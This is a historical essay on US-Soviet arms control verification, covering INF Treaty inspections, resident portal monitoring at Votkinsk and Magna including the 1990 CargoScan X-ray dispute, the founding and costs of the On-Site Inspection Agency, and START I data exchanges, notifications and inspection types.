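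The missile totals are undisputed. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 239 SS-23s. Soviet officers particularly resented losing the SS-23, a new missile whose range the Soviet side put at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500.

The short-notice inspections continued after the last missile had been eliminated. When the Soviet Union broke up, six of its successor states had sites open to inspection, and American inspectors gained new points of entry in Minsk, Almaty and Kiev. By June 1994 each side had made 105 short-notice inspections, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). This was the maximum the treaty allowed in its first six years.

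Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) gives a total of 1,391 inspections over all 13 years, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. The United States carried out more largely because the Soviet Union had more sites to inspect and more missiles to destroy. The 540 must have been counted differently from the On-Site Inspection Agency's earlier figure, which was already 554 Soviet and Russian inspections by 1994, including 279 for continuous monitoring at Magna.

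The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of violating the ban with the 9M729 cruise missile, it could no longer send INF inspectors, even to sites previously listed for inspection.

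## 1988 to 2009: resident inspectors at the factory gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty banned producing missiles as well as possessing them, and the production ban was hard to check at one Soviet factory. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled three of the banned types, the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23. It continued to assemble the SS-25, an ICBM the treaty allowed.

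An SS-25 leaving the plant looked much like an SS-20 from the outside. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar railcars, in canisters of similar size and weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of Harahan's history. The clearest differences were inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in the length of the hidden second stage, which measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

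Trembley (1990) pointed out in *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* that the SS-25's canister was also large enough to carry an SS-20. The Soviets could therefore, in principle, have shipped an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) found it unclear why they would want to hide a less capable missile in the canister of a more capable one. The question was fair, but the administration would have had trouble defending a treaty in Washington if its only answer was that the Soviets had no motive to cheat.

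### The rules at the gate

The American residents at Votkinsk, up to 30 at a time, watched the exits day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. They had to stay outside the plant, so the Soviet Union could keep its manufacturing methods secret, but they could still examine the finished missiles, which had to leave through the gate.

Inspectors had the right to weigh and measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. If a railcar was big and heavy enough to carry an SS-20 in its canister, they could also use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Soviet negotiators in Geneva had proposed letting the Americans use such sensors.

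Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a missile at random and have the Soviets open its canister so that inspectors could look inside. These openings could deter cheating but not rule it out. If the plant had shipped 40 missiles in a year, inspectors would have had a one-in-five chance of finding a single disguised SS-20. An imaging device could examine every missile, so the American government did not regard the system at Votkinsk as fully operational until it had one.

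The treaty granted these rights because the Soviet Union assembled a ground-launched ballistic missile that resembled a banned one. If, at any time after the second year, it went 12 months without assembling such a missile, each country would lose the right to monitor the other's plant until assembly resumed.

### Why the Soviets went to Utah

The United States had no equivalent of Votkinsk, because it was not building a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. To keep the arrangement reciprocal, the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a US plant that had once made INF missiles or parts of them. The two governments agreed on Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 to 1987.

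The Magna plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had to declare any vehicle large enough to contain the first stage of a Pershing II and send it out along a special road past the Soviet inspectors. The inspectors checked whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. In December 1989 the two sides reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres, so the rule also covered somewhat shorter cargo.

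The two teams ended up with very different equipment:

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Banned products before the treaty | SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23 missiles | Pershing II rocket motors |
| Permitted products afterwards | SS-25 missiles | Other rocket motors |
| Television cameras in 1989 | 28 | 4 |
| Measuring vehicles from outside | Infrared scanner linked to a computer | Long pole with black and white stripes |
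| Looking inside canisters | X-ray machine from March 1990, and eight openings a year | No X-ray machine |

The Soviet Union also had the right to install an X-ray machine at Magna, but chose not to. Some of the difference in equipment came from the task, since a tape measure was enough to find a Pershing stage but could not distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 in a closed canister. That does not explain the 28 cameras, though, and the Los Angeles Times reported that one early lesson of the treaty was that the United States had sometimes used technological "overkill". The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the most complicated item there, also caused a crisis.

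### The CargoScan dispute

The American X-ray machine was known commercially as CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, where a 9-million-electron-volt source sent X-rays through the car to a detector on the other side. American inspectors used the image to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage and determine whether the missile was an SS-20.

The machine did not exist when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. It cost between $6 million and $14 million and took longer to build than the Americans had expected. Senator Jesse Helms, who distrusted arms agreements with the Soviets, complained that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988.

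The Soviets had reason to be careful about the imaging machine. The treaty allowed inspectors to view only a "slice" of the missile, but a powerful enough machine might reveal details of the rocket motor, perhaps even the composition of the fuel. Soviet officials asked for extensive test results and technical documents, and American officials privately called these requests reasonable.

In June 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets still had to approve the technical documents and finish the building, and the Americans still had to ship and test the equipment. The Soviets then had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures before any scanning could start. A memorandum of agreement signed on 21 December 1989 authorized the X-ray scanner and set the rules for installing it. The X-ray source was installed in January 1990, and American experts declared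 the system ready.

In late February 1990 the Soviets objected to the arrangements for storing the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets worried about how the beam would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details it might show. They probably objected to the tapes because of the second worry, since a tape would keep whatever the machine had recorded. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each point by citing the treaty and the December agreement, but did not persuade the Soviets.

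On 1 March a railcar came out of the gate. Peterson's inspectors measured it by hand and confirmed that it held a missile, and he asked for a scan. The Soviets would not move it into the CargoScan building. The two sides agreed to put it in another building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked. It stayed there for eight days.

Two Washington Post columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the unarmed Americans. Lifflander, who was there, denied it, writing that the two soldiers with the railcar carried rifles, as usual, and never pointed them at anyone. During the wait they put the rifles on the floor while the group threw a foam football around. The plant's managers were more worried about the fines the Soviet Defence Ministry had threatened for late deliveries. They told the Americans that the bill had reached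 $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving, and that more would follow without scans. The Federation of American Scientists records that Peterson called this a denial of American rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The Americans shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The missile then left, and two more followed the same day.

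The Americans inspected those two railcars by hand but did not scan them. This left a gap, because external measurements could not rule out an SS-20. The episode also showed how little resident inspectors can do when the host stops cooperating, since they could measure, photograph and object but could not hold a train.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look led the American group, and Lev Kokurin, from the defence industry, led the Soviet group. After five days with the people who ran the site, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan make its intended measurements. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

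Baker's protest made the matter urgent, but the settlement was technical. It was possible because the two sides disagreed only about how to run the X-ray machine, and the experts could change that without making it less useful. The Soviet Union had already accepted in 1987, and again in December 1989, that the Americans could X-ray missiles. Opening the canister also helped, since it answered the main question about the first missile before the diplomats had settled anything. According to Lifflander, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which presumably made it easier for the Soviets to compromise.

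### Counting missiles under START I

Under the INF Treaty, the American inspectors at Votkinsk had to verify that no SS-20s were leaving the plant. After START I took effect in December 1994, they also had to count the mobile ICBMs that left, because the new treaty permitted these missiles but limited them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists three plants for continuous monitoring. The United States could monitor Votkinsk and the Pavlograd plant in Ukraine, which assembled the SS-24. The Soviet Union could monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper missile.

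American monitors started work at both Votkinsk and Pavlograd in January 1995, but monitoring continued only at Votkinsk after Pavlograd closed as a monitoring site on 31 May that year by agreement with Ukraine, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The paper is from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which took over the American inspections. Inspectors could still visit Pavlograd as a "suspect site" to check for secret assembly.

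Promontory never had monitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States* noted that by December 1997 the former Soviet side had not used its right to send them there. The right lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper.

INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk and Magna five weeks later, on 31 May 2001. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, but the Russians went home, so an arrangement that had begun with a team in each country was now one-sided. The Russians' inspection rights at Magna had run out. RIA Novosti (2009) connected their departure with the end of American ICBM production, which explains the loss of Promontory better than that of Magna.

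START I did not allow X-ray imaging. Monitors measured and visually inspected each canister, and recorded the unique identifier on every SS-25 and every SS-27, its successor. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* barred them from inspecting a declared missile further once they had viewed and measured it. For any other vehicle, a Russian escort had to satisfy them that no missile was inside.

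### What the count added to satellites

A satellite can photograph a missile factory and the trains leaving it, but not the inside of a closed railcar. It also passes overhead only at certain times, while the monitors at Votkinsk were always at the gate. Their constant presence mattered most for mobile missiles, because a missile on a truck can move between satellite passes and may appear in two photographs or in none.

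Every new missile had to leave the plant once, and inspectors could count it most easily then. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (Lewis 2009) explains that the monitoring was meant to give some confidence that Russia was not preparing to break out of the treaty by building missiles designed to be hard to find.

The Americans could also check Russia's total by combining the count of missiles leaving Votkinsk with the data base. If Russia had declared 300 mobile missiles, 20 new ones had left Votkinsk and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 10, Russia should have had 310, less any used in test flights. Serial numbers strengthened the check because an inspector who found a new missile at a base could ask whether the monitors had seen its number at the gate. START I's other controls on mobile missiles depended on the same records.

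Monitoring the gates could not find missiles that Russia had built and hidden before the count began, and it covered only the declared plant. Satellites and suspect-site inspections had to guard against a secret factory elsewhere. But the monitors had ruled out secret production through a few extra shifts at Votkinsk, and a secret ICBM factory would have been a far larger undertaking.

### The closing of Votkinsk

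START I and the monitors' right to be at Votkinsk were both due to expire on 5 December 2009. By then Russia was building all its ICBMs there, and the commander of its missile forces, Nikolai Solovtsov, had said that Russia would start assembling and deploying a new one, the RS-24, once the treaty was over.

American politicians disagreed about who was to blame for the closure. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama officials had told Congress they "got stuck" with a deal made under George W. Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had run verification policy under Bush, replied that there was no deal, only a proposal sent to Moscow in the autumn of 2008. The proposal would have limited warheads but not missiles, so it left out Votkinsk because there was no need to count every missile Russia made. Obama's negotiators wanted to limit both, and DeSutter said nothing had stopped them from asking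 to bring back inspections at Votkinsk.

Her reasoning about the limits was sound, but getting monitoring at Votkinsk back was harder than she suggested. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis was astonished by the idea that the new administration could simply have added it. Russia had hosted American monitors for eight years while having none of its own in the United States, and it insisted that the next treaty not put foreign monitors on its territory, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*. The previous American administration had already offered to do without monitoring at Votkinsk, so Russia had little reason to grant it to the new one.

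It is less clear how hard the Obama administration tried to keep inspectors at Votkinsk. The Washington Times reported that the administration had decided not to seek an agreement for them to stay. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009), citing media reports and experts, says the United States pressed for an extension and Moscow refused. The two accounts may describe different stages of the talks.

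Republicans in Congress took the loss of the monitors seriously. One Senate aide warned that Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles without the United States knowing. That seems too pessimistic, since Russia had built only dozens in the previous 15 years and would have had to expand production enormously. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the damage depended on what replaced the monitors, and mentioned inspections, data exchange and the tracking of test flights. These could help detect a large build-up, but none counted missiles as they left the factory. New START later replaced the monitors with a 48-hour notification.

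The two governments closed the site in an orderly way under an agreement they signed in October 2009, which Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) reproduces. It required the Americans to hand over a last monthly report in the usual form before they left. Equipment under "dual key" control, which presumably neither side could open alone, was to go back to the United States. The Russians would examine everything the Americans took away, and would get back the five buildings that Soviet workers had put up for the INF inspectors. The Americans had named four of the buildings after Presidents Washington, Jefferson, Lincoln and Roosevelt. The last 20 monitors left on 4 December, the day before the treaty expired.

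## The inspectors and the cost of hosting them

When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, the United States had no inspection service. It needed people to inspect about 130 Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around 31 American ones, and it did not know how soon they would have to start. Some experts expected the treaty to take effect on 1 April 1988, with inspections beginning in May.

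A ten-person military task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel had begun planning a week before the signing. According to Harahan, Daniel recalled that he had no money and no people. The task force first had to decide which department should run the inspections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the civilian body that advised on treaties, had 188 people and a budget of $29 million, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people and $293 billion. The task force concluded that only the Pentagon could find the staff in time. The service chiefs were also uneasy about having Soviet inspectors on their bases.

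The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a larger part in the work, and each got a senior post in the new organization. The arms control agency supplied the principal deputy director, and the State Department a deputy for negotiations. The FBI director picked a third deputy, Edward Curran, for counterintelligence.

The harder decision was whether the new body should stand alone or belong to the Defense Nuclear Agency, which already had the staff and systems to support it. Daniel feared that a subordinate office would lose out when it competed for people and money. The Pentagon's leaders agreed, and on 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered a separate On-Site Inspection Agency. In 1998 the Pentagon merged it with other offices, including the Defense Nuclear Agency's successor, to form the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

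### Attachés, linguists and missile crews

Roland Lajoie, the first director, had spent much of his career trying to see Soviet weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *'A Changing Relationship'* reports that as an army attaché in Moscow he photographed parades and their night rehearsals, and took trains through areas where satellites had spotted possible SS-20 bases. He later commanded the American liaison mission that observed Soviet forces in East Germany. A Soviet sentry there shot and killed one of his officers, Major Arthur Nicholson, in 1985. In 1988, Lajoie and a Soviet colonel sheltered from the rain inside an SS-20 canister at a secret test range.

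The agency's first 40 people reported for work on 8 February 1988 in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters in Washington. By mid-March it had identified 200 inspectors and 50 escorts. Many of the officers had been attachés or had advanced degrees in Soviet studies, and many of the sergeants were Russian linguists.

Lajoie interviewed each team leader himself. There was no time for a full training programme or detailed guidance, and a leader at a Soviet base would be out of direct contact with Washington. Harahan quotes him as wanting, above all, "somebody whose judgment I could trust." Most of the first 20 leaders had at least 15 years of service, and they spoke Russian.

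A standard team had ten members. According to Lajoie, the leader was usually a lieutenant colonel or a navy commander, with a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union. The team also included two linguists, several technical specialists and analysts from other government agencies, and some young soldiers and airmen from the Pershing and cruise missile units that the treaty was abolishing. Lajoie found that these missile operators made a unique contribution, presumably because they knew from experience how such a unit works. At Votkinsk, by contrast, five of the agency's officers supervised the site, but most of the Americans were civilians employed by a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

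The recruits took a course taught by treaty negotiators and Soviet specialists. Then, between April and June 1988, the agency held mock inspections at all 31 American sites, with one team playing the Soviet inspectors and another escorting them. The "Soviet" team spoke Russian and worked from the real site diagrams, and the teams usually went over each site twice.

Two of Lajoie's colonels had wanted to postpone these exercises because the logistics were not ready and several team leaders were unavailable. Lajoie refused, and seems to have been right. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, thought the country was better off making its mistakes before the real inspections began. He also noticed that the agency owned almost nothing and had to persuade bases, airlift crews and security offices to do the work. The exercises gave them some practice too.

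Meanwhile, Lajoie was negotiating practical details with the Soviets. In three rounds of talks in Moscow, Washington and Vienna, the two delegations settled more than a hundred questions that the treaty had left open, including aircraft call signs and whether an inspector could carry a flashlight.

Transport was also a problem, because commercial flights could not meet the nine-hour deadline for getting a Soviet team to the site it had named. Leasing aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year, so the Air Force took on the job. The agency also set up staging posts at air bases near Frankfurt and Tokyo so that American teams could enter and leave the Soviet Union without returning to Washington each time. At times in July and August 1988, fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 people were at headquarters.

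The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Arms Control* (1991) that a government should identify and hire its inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect. The government also needs money for this before ratification. The Pentagon had managed with about four months, but it could borrow experienced people from the largest organization in the country.

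After the first year, Lajoie expected the agency to shrink. The missiles would be gone by 1991, and he hoped that guarding the gate at Votkinsk would become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity." He added that new treaties would change this, and treaties on nuclear tests, conventional forces, chemical weapons and strategic missiles followed. The agency grew from 241 people in 1990 to 517 in 1991 and, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *On-Site Inspection Agency*, to 760 by 1994.

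### One agency for both jobs

The same agency sent inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States and at American bases in Europe. Lajoie liked this arrangement because the treaty depended heavily on reciprocity. If an American team insisted on measuring something at a Soviet base, a Soviet team could insist on the same thing in Arizona a week later. People who did both jobs would think about that before making a demand. They also knew which requests were awkward for a host and which excuses were weak.

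The arrangement could in theory have made inspectors too lenient, since an easy inspection abroad might lead to an easy one at home. Lajoie denied that his teams were at all lenient with the Soviets, and the long argument over X-rays at Votkinsk supports him.

The Soviet Union combined even more functions in one agency. Its counterpart to Lajoie's agency was the Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, in the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, under General Major Vladimir Medvedev. The American centre of the same name was a communications office with a staff of 17 in the State Department. Medvedev's centre also exchanged the treaty's notifications, but in the autumn of 1987 it became responsible for inspecting and escorting as well. Medvedev told a Soviet newspaper in 1989 that this structure was better for carrying out the treaty. It was probably quicker, since the office that received notice of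 an American team's arrival also had to meet the team.

Medvedev had more inspectors to escort than Lajoie did. On the day in 1989 when Lajoie described the work, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviets were at American sites.

### Who judged compliance

Inspectors could only record what they found, so American teams sent their reports to Washington, where officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the arms control agency and other bodies discussed them in National Security Council committees. The president and his senior advisers made the final decision.

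This division made sense because inspectors at one base could not know what satellites had detected elsewhere, and legal points determined whether some apparent violations were real. For example, the Soviets once complained about an old Pershing launcher that the United States had not declared. According to the Los Angeles Times, the treaty did not cover the launcher because it belonged to the West German air force.

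The separation also protected the inspectors' working relationship with their hosts. An officer who had to accuse the base commander of cheating before leaving would have found the next visit much harder. But officials in Washington had to rely heavily on the written report, which contained only what the team had thought worth recording.

### What the host had to protect

A foreign inspector who came to count missiles could also notice how a base was run or read a maintenance chart. Hosts therefore prepared a site before the inspectors saw it. Lajoie told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet bases had been "pretty much vacuumed." Training and maintenance had stopped, ordinary traffic had disappeared, and the Soviets had covered up wall notices and serial numbers. The Americans did the same at their bases. Under later treaties, hosts also covered reentry vehicles.

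The base therefore lost a day or more of normal work for each visit. It is doubtful whether any published estimate includes that cost.

At private companies, most employees had no reason to expect Soviet inspectors. One of the plants open to inspection was a Martin Marietta factory in Middle River, Maryland, which had once made launchers for the Pershing I. Before a Soviet team arrived on 4 August 1988 to confirm that the plant no longer made them, the managers held mock inspections and briefed more than 4,000 workers on the treaty and on security. GAO later suggested that the government should let contractors respond to proposals affecting their property, which implies that some companies had learned of their obligations late.

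The host also protected itself by limiting where inspectors could go. At Cape Canaveral, where the United States launches many kinds of rocket, a Soviet team could inspect only the former Pershing II launch complex, its assembly buildings and the road between them.

Escorts had the most work at Magna, because the Soviet inspectors lived nearby. From April 1989 they lived in a housing complex in West Jordan, a Utah suburb about five miles from the plant. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) explains that escorts had to accompany resident inspectors whenever they left their quarters, and that interpreters had to be available at all times. It estimates that each three-week rotation took 50 to 60 Americans to host the Soviets at Magna, compared with 30 to staff the American side at Votkinsk.

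The host could do little to punish an inspector who spied, because inspectors had much the same immunity from arrest and prosecution as diplomats. If the FBI had caught a Soviet inspector stealing documents, the United States could not have tried him unless Moscow waived his immunity. The treaty provided for consultations to establish whether an abuse had occurred and to prevent another. Prevention was therefore much more useful than prosecution, which helps explain why the agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence from the start. Customs officers could also search inspectors' baggage, which made it harder to smuggle in equipment.

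### What it cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated what the United States would spend on carrying out the INF Treaty, in millions of 1990 dollars. Its figures separate the cost of hosting Soviet inspectors from the cost of inspecting Soviet sites:

| | Hosting at American sites | Inspecting at Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time costs** | | |
| Missile eliminations | 55–135 | 15–30 |
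| Baseline and closeout inspections | 10–55 | 15–25 |
| Setting up portal monitoring | 105–110 | 45–50 |
| Total | 170–300 | 75–105 |
| **Annual costs** | | |
| Short-notice inspections | 1–10 | 1–2 |
| Portal monitoring | 20–30 | 10–20 |
| Total | 21–40 | 11–22 |

The United States also had one-time costs of $5 million to $15 million for planning and $50 million to $100 million for research and development. Management added $5 million to $15 million a year.

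By these estimates, hosting Soviet inspectors cost the United States about twice as much as sending its own. The comparison is slightly unfair because the hosting figure for eliminations presumably includes the cost of destroying the American missiles, which the United States would have had to pay even without inspections. Excluding eliminations, the one-time costs are $115 million to $165 million for hosting and $60 million to $75 million for inspecting, which is still a ratio of about two to one.

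The cost of ordinary visits does not explain the difference. A short-notice inspection cost the United States at most about $115,000, whether it was inspecting or hosting. The inspecting country paid for its own staff and their travel to the point of entry, and the host paid for escorts, meals, lodging and transport inside the country.

Most of the difference came from Magna. The government decided to improve communications security in the surrounding area so that the resident Soviets could not collect information unrelated to the treaty, presumably by intercepting telephone and radio traffic. The Congressional Budget Office cites a reported cost of about $100 million, which would account for nearly all of the $105 million to $110 million in the table. Since the United States had opened Magna largely for reciprocity, this was in effect part of the cost of having Americans at Votkinsk.

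The Soviet Union seems to have been more careful with money. It sent many of its inspectors on Aeroflot, the Soviet commercial airline, even though this gave the Americans more warning.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend between $775 million and $1.55 billion over the INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections. By 1987, the country had spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II and $3.45 billion on the ground-launched cruise missile, according to GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988). GAO's *INF Treaty* (1989) reports that the units operating the American missiles had about 16,700 authorized positions when the treaty took effect. The inspection agency had 241 people in 1990.

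None of these figures is exact. The budget office counted the full economic cost, including military salaries and wear on aircraft, not all of which was new spending. GAO had difficulty identifying the actual costs because agencies did not always record treaty work separately and left out the pay of full-time military staff. The agency's budget alone therefore understated the cost.

### A licence to spy?

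For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as a cover for espionage. When it accepted inspections in 1987, the FBI and the CIA began to worry that Soviet inspectors would spy on the United States.

There is little evidence that inspectors broke the rules. By June 1989 the Americans had carried out 245 inspection missions and the Soviets 97, and neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some inspectors may still have tried, and a government might have kept an incident quiet, but the treaty's determined opponents in Washington would have been glad to publicize one. Shevardnadze later wrote that he had not heard a single complaint that inspections had compromised anyone's security. However, he was defending his own policy, and Soviet officials had certainly worried about what the X-ray machine at Votkinsk might show.

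The critics were right that inspectors gathered intelligence without breaking any rules. The American teams included intelligence-minded people by design, among them former attachés and analysts who had studied Soviet missiles for years. Lajoie admitted to some "professional excitement" at standing inside the canister of a missile he had been coveting. The SS-20 was about to be destroyed, so its secrets were losing value, but at Votkinsk the Americans also got close to the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was keeping.

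Supporters replied that access was reciprocal and limited. The limits are the stronger argument. Inspection was a poor way to spy because the treaty restricted sites, equipment and photographs, and the host had hours to prepare beforehand.

The two sides had the same legal rights of access, but the Americans could visit about four times as many sites, in a country that had been far more secretive, so they probably learned more. Escorts and boundaries were also less reassuring at the two missile plants, where foreign inspectors stayed for weeks at a time. The $100 million spent around Magna suggests that American officials did not think these limits were enough there.

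Hosting Soviet inspectors made some US officials more cautious about the next treaty. In 1989 one official predicted that the negotiators of a strategic arms treaty would pay more attention to the drawbacks of having Soviet inspectors in the United States, which officials called the "Red-on-Blue dimension". The United States was considering inspections of suspect sites, which could take Soviet teams into factories that had never made a treaty-limited weapon. The Congressional Budget Office thought that a host might get 24 hours to cover sensitive equipment, or might be able to refuse a visit and answer the inspectors' questions another way. A refusal might sometimes rest on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

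## 1991 to 2009: START I and the most detailed inspection regime

Under the INF Treaty, any SS-20 at a Soviet base after May 1991 would have been a violation. START I, which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, let both sides keep large numbers of long-range missiles. An additional SS-25 broke the treaty only if it was undeclared or took the Soviet Union over a limit, and an inspector could not determine either by looking at the missile.

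The treaty cut both arsenals but left thousands of warheads in place. The Bush administration's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* gives the numbers that the two sides declared as of 1 September 1990. Each had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to get down to the limits:

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
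| Warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

No inspection team could count 1,600 delivery vehicles when some were always at sea or on the road, so the negotiators added many local limits that an inspector could check without knowing the national total. According to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, each side had to base its road-mobile missiles in *restricted areas* of at most five square kilometres. Each area could have no more than ten launchers, and only enough shelters for the launchers declared there. A mobile base could keep two spare missiles of each type at its maintenance facility, but storage depots for those missiles had to be at least 100 kilometres from where the launchers operated. Neither side could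 keep long-range nuclear cruise missiles at air bases for bombers that were not equipped to carry them.

Under START I, a third spare missile at the maintenance facility was a violation no matter how many missiles the country had elsewhere. In this respect the treaty worked like the INF Treaty, because inspectors could look for something that should not be there.

The treaty also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, because a submarine hidden in a tunnel might escape a warhead inspection. The Soviet Union had once been building three such tunnels.

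### The memorandum of understanding

The START I data base was a memorandum of understanding with ten annexes. It listed the number, type and location of each side's weapons, the technical characteristics of each type, and the bases, factories, depots and test ranges where the weapons could be. It also set how many warheads each existing type of missile counted as carrying.

The first data described the forces of September 1990. Each side had to update them within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and then send a complete new set every six months. By 1 February each year, it also had to forecast how many deployed weapons of each type it would have at the end of December. The forecast was not binding, but a government that expected to exceed it had to give 30 days' notice.

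Either side could publish the 1990 data and the accompanying photographs, but the two had to consult before releasing later data. They put the map coordinates and site diagrams in a separate, classified agreement. The INF memorandum had openly given the position of each base to the second of latitude and longitude. START I normally required coordinates only to the nearest minute, which is a little under two kilometres from north to south. If two similar-looking places were too close together to tell apart, the other side could ask for more detail. The two governments were presumably more careful with START because its bases would still have working missiles after inspection, while the INF bases had been about to close.

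The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that each side reported the serial numbers of mobile missiles separately from the memorandum, giving the number and location of every mobile ICBM that existed when the treaty took effect.

### Eighty-two kinds of notice

Between the six-monthly updates, notifications kept the data current. The physicist David Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, counted 82 types. Each side sent them through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and the receiving centre had to acknowledge them within an hour. These examples come from the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty Between the United States* and the Soviet Union:

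| Event | Deadline for the notice |
|---|---|
| A new plant starts producing missiles | 90 days before the first one leaves |
| The first prototype of a new missile leaves its plant | 48 hours before |
| Workers start digging a new silo | 5 days after |
| A spare missile moves between facilities | 48 hours after the journey ends |
| A deployed mobile missile moves to another facility | 24 hours before departure and 48 hours after arrival |
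| A heavy bomber spends more than 24 hours visiting another base | 8 hours after the first 24 hours |
| A side starts destroying a weapon | 30 days before |

The notices helped analysts understand what their satellites detected. For example, if a satellite photographed an SS-25 launcher on a public road 300 kilometres from its base, the photograph could confirm a move that Russia had announced the day before. Without such a notice, the United States would have a specific movement to ask Russia about.

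### Twelve kinds of inspection

The treaty provided for nine types of inspection and three types of exhibition, at which the host displayed its weapons for the other side to examine. The Bush administration's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out most of the rules below. Days are counted from the treaty's entry into force on 5 December 1994.

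| Type | Purpose | Timing | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data inspection | Confirm the first declaration for each facility | Days 45 to 165 | One per declared facility |
| Data update inspection | Confirm later declarations | From day 165 | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections; two per facility |
| Suspect-site inspection | Confirm that listed plants are not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs | From day 165 | Part of the same 15 |
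| New facility inspection | Confirm the data for a new facility | From day 45, within 60 days of the notice | One per new facility |
| Reentry vehicle inspection | Confirm that a missile carries no more warheads than its type counts for | From day 165 | 10 a year; two per base |
| Post-dispersal inspection | Confirm that mobile missiles have returned from an exercise | After each exercise | Up to 40 percent of the bases involved |
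| Conversion or elimination inspection | Confirm that a side has converted or destroyed weapons by the agreed procedures | From day 45 | As needed |
| Close-out inspection | Confirm that a facility has given up its treaty role | Within 60 days of the notice | One per closed facility |
| Formerly declared facility inspection | Confirm that a closed facility has not resumed that role | From day 165 | 3 a year; two per facility |
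| Technical characteristics exhibition | Check the declared dimensions of missiles and mobile launchers | By day 45 | One for each type and variant |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Show how to tell different bombers and cruise missiles apart | By day 45 | One for each type and variant |
| Baseline exhibition | Confirm that non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers meet the conversion rules | Days 45 to 165 | Every declared aircraft of these kinds |

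Continuous monitoring at the factory gates was a separate right.

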